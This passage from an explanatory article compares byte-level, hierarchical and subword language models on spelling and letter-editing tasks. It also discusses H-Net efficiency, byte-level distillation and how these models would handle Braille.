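A model that receives letters separately still has to learn how to work with them. When the exercises were mixed with ordinary text, even the pure byte-level model scored only 55.8 per cent. It spelled out words correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, although this only required copying letters it had received separately. It inserted letters correctly 33.6 per cent of the time and swapped them correctly 25.3 per cent.

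The hierarchical models came close to the pure model when trained only on the exercises, but fell further behind in the mixed training. Three of them did worse than the subword model. The design that most resembles Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer scored lowest, at 17.8 per cent. It has one byte-level layer, followed by 18 word-level layers and five more byte-level layers.

This is one possible explanation for Bolmo's small gain from bytes. Another is that Olmo 3 had already learned a lot about the letters in its tokens during its much longer training. The small models in this experiment lacked that training, so the gap between bytes and subwords may be wider here than in a full-sized model.

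Model size also changed how the hierarchical designs compared with one another. Among the 12-layer models trained only on the exercises, designs with half their layers on words scored from 10.2 per cent (alternating layers) to 78.5 per cent (word-level layers near the start), while the pure model scored 94.0 per cent. Averaged over both kinds of training, the alternating design with the fewest byte-level layers gained 55.4 points between the two sizes, while the design resembling Bolmo gained 4.1. Hierarchical models might therefore catch up at larger sizes, but it is hard to predict which ones from results at 400 million parameters.

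Edman and Fraser recommend alternating between byte-level and word-level layers for developers who lack the resources for a pure byte-level model. A model with 18 of its 24 layers operating on words trained twice as fast as the pure byte-level model and used less than half the memory.

### Why attention to letters matters

Edman and Fraser also examined which part of a layer needs access to the bytes. They started with a 12-layer model in which only the first and last layers worked on bytes, then switched either the attention or the feed-forward part of the ten middle layers from words to bytes.

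| Ten middle layers | Exercises only | Exercises in ordinary text | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts on words | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.17 |
| Only feed-forward on bytes | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.43 |
| Only attention on bytes | 64.0% | 23.9% | 1.31 |
| Both parts on bytes (pure model) | 94.0% | 31.2% | 1.00 |

When only one part of the model was changed, almost all of the improvement came from changing attention. This makes sense because editing a word involves moving information between letters. To delete the w from "newest", for example, the model must copy the e before it and then skip to the e after it. Byte-level attention lets the model look up each letter separately, while word-level attention only lets it look up the whole word.

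The subword models that Hiraoka and Inui probed also seemed to use attention to retrieve letters, but they had to get every letter of a token from a single vector. A model with byte-level attention can attend directly to individual letters.

The lack of byte-level attention does not fully explain these results. The subword model of the same size also lacks it, yet scored 35.5 per cent after practising only the exercises, while the model with both parts on words scored zero. Edman and Fraser suggest that a model with so few byte-level layers has the same problem with letters as a subword model, and also has the difficulty of working with a small vocabulary.

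Byte-level attention also slowed training from 2.17 to 1.31 times the speed of the pure model, erasing most of the time saved by grouping.

In this experiment, reading bytes helped the 12-layer models greatly with letter tasks but showed no sign of helping with ordinary language. On three standard tests of science, word prediction and everyday reasoning, the pure byte-level model averaged 41.2 per cent and the subword model 42.4 per cent.

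Edman and Fraser used only small models trained on English alone. They expect similar results in other languages with Latin letters, but not necessarily in Chinese, which has far more characters and shorter words. Dividing text at spaces also doesn't suit some languages. Because it used only English, the experiment can't test whether bytes lose their advantage in a fully fragmented script.

### Making byte-level models more efficient

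Developers are unlikely to accept slower models just for better performance on letter tasks, so other researchers have looked for general advantages. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026, reports results for newer H-Nets. An H-Net learns where to divide the text as part of its main training, while Bolmo learns to copy a tokenizer's boundaries. In Cartesia's example, a two-level model first divides "The end of tokens" into its four words and then groups these into "The end of" and "tokens".

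In a controlled comparison, H-Nets with one level of grouping matched the performance of ordinary subword models with as little as a third to a fifth of the computation. A larger H-Net with two levels outperformed an existing open subword model with 3 billion parameters, using a tenth of the computation and data. The controlled comparison is better evidence about the effect of using bytes, because differences in training text or methods may have contributed to the larger model's advantage.

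Cartesia develops H-Nets and sells speech models and voice agents, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The results concern general efficiency, so they aren't evidence about spelling. The older H-Nets that Minixhofer and colleagues tested did worse than a subword model on CUTE, though they may differ in many ways from the new ones.

Another approach is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible continuation. *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了* ("New Meta research: byte models break the ceiling after distillation"; henry, 2026) describes a study by Meta and the University of Washington that distils a subword teacher into a byte-level student.

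Distillation normally compares probabilities for whole tokens. With Llama 3 8B as the teacher, each position has 128,256 probabilities, which take so much space to store that developers usually keep only the highest. A byte-level student needs only a little over 256 probabilities at each position, so developers can keep the complete set.

The teacher's probabilities first have to be converted from tokens to bytes. One of the study's two methods adds a marker to the end of every token and then divides the probability among the bytes step by step. Here is an invented example in which the teacher expects "new" with a probability of 50 per cent, "newest" with 20, "net" with 20 and "low" with 10:

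| Bytes so far | Probabilities for what comes next |
|---|---|
| (none) | n 90%, l 10% |
| n | e 100% |
| ne | w 78%, t 22% |
| new | end of token 71%, e 29% |

Multiplying the probabilities along the path for "new" gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.78 × 0.71, or about 0.5, which is the teacher's original probability. The end marker keeps "new" separate from the beginning of "newest", as the end of a group does in Bolmo.

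The researchers predict that, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher, byte-level distillation will overtake token-level distillation as training increases and reach a maximum average accuracy 4 percentage points higher. These are projections from smaller training runs, and they concern average accuracy across tasks. If they hold, a developer could choose a byte-level student for its general performance, and the model would also have access to individual letters.

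### Byte-level models and Braille

Neither Minixhofer and colleagues nor Edman and Fraser tested Braille, and there seems to be no published comparison of byte-level and subword models on Braille with matched training. The closest is prasanthmj's switch from T5-small to a byte-level model for Grade 2 Braille. Its success doesn't show how much using bytes helped, because a pretrained byte-level model already has a trained vector for every byte it receives, while T5-small had to learn its added Braille vectors from scratch.

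If a subword tokenizer splits Unicode Braille into single bytes, a pure byte-level model receives exactly the same sequence (E2 A0 89 for the letter c), so any advantage on Braille would have to come from its training. On the print side of a translation, however, the byte-level model would receive the letters of "cat" separately, which a subword model normally doesn't.

Hierarchical models could shorten the Braille input, but their grouping rules may not suit it. Bolmo learns to imitate Olmo's tokenizer. If that tokenizer splits Braille into single bytes and Bolmo follows it, every byte will form its own group, and the large stack will process as many positions as in Olmo. A rule that divides text only at ordinary spaces could make groups that are too long. Braille text may use the blank cell, U+2800, between words, and the rule would then treat a whole line as one group. An H-Net could in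 principle learn to group the three bytes of each cell, but only if its training text included enough Braille.

Byte-level input should make more difference in Braille ASCII, where each cell is one byte. In contracted Braille, "farmers" is `f>m}s`, and a byte-level model always receives those five cells separately. A subword tokenizer may join some of them, so the same contraction could end up in different tokens in different words. The byte-level model would still have to learn that `}` stands for "er".
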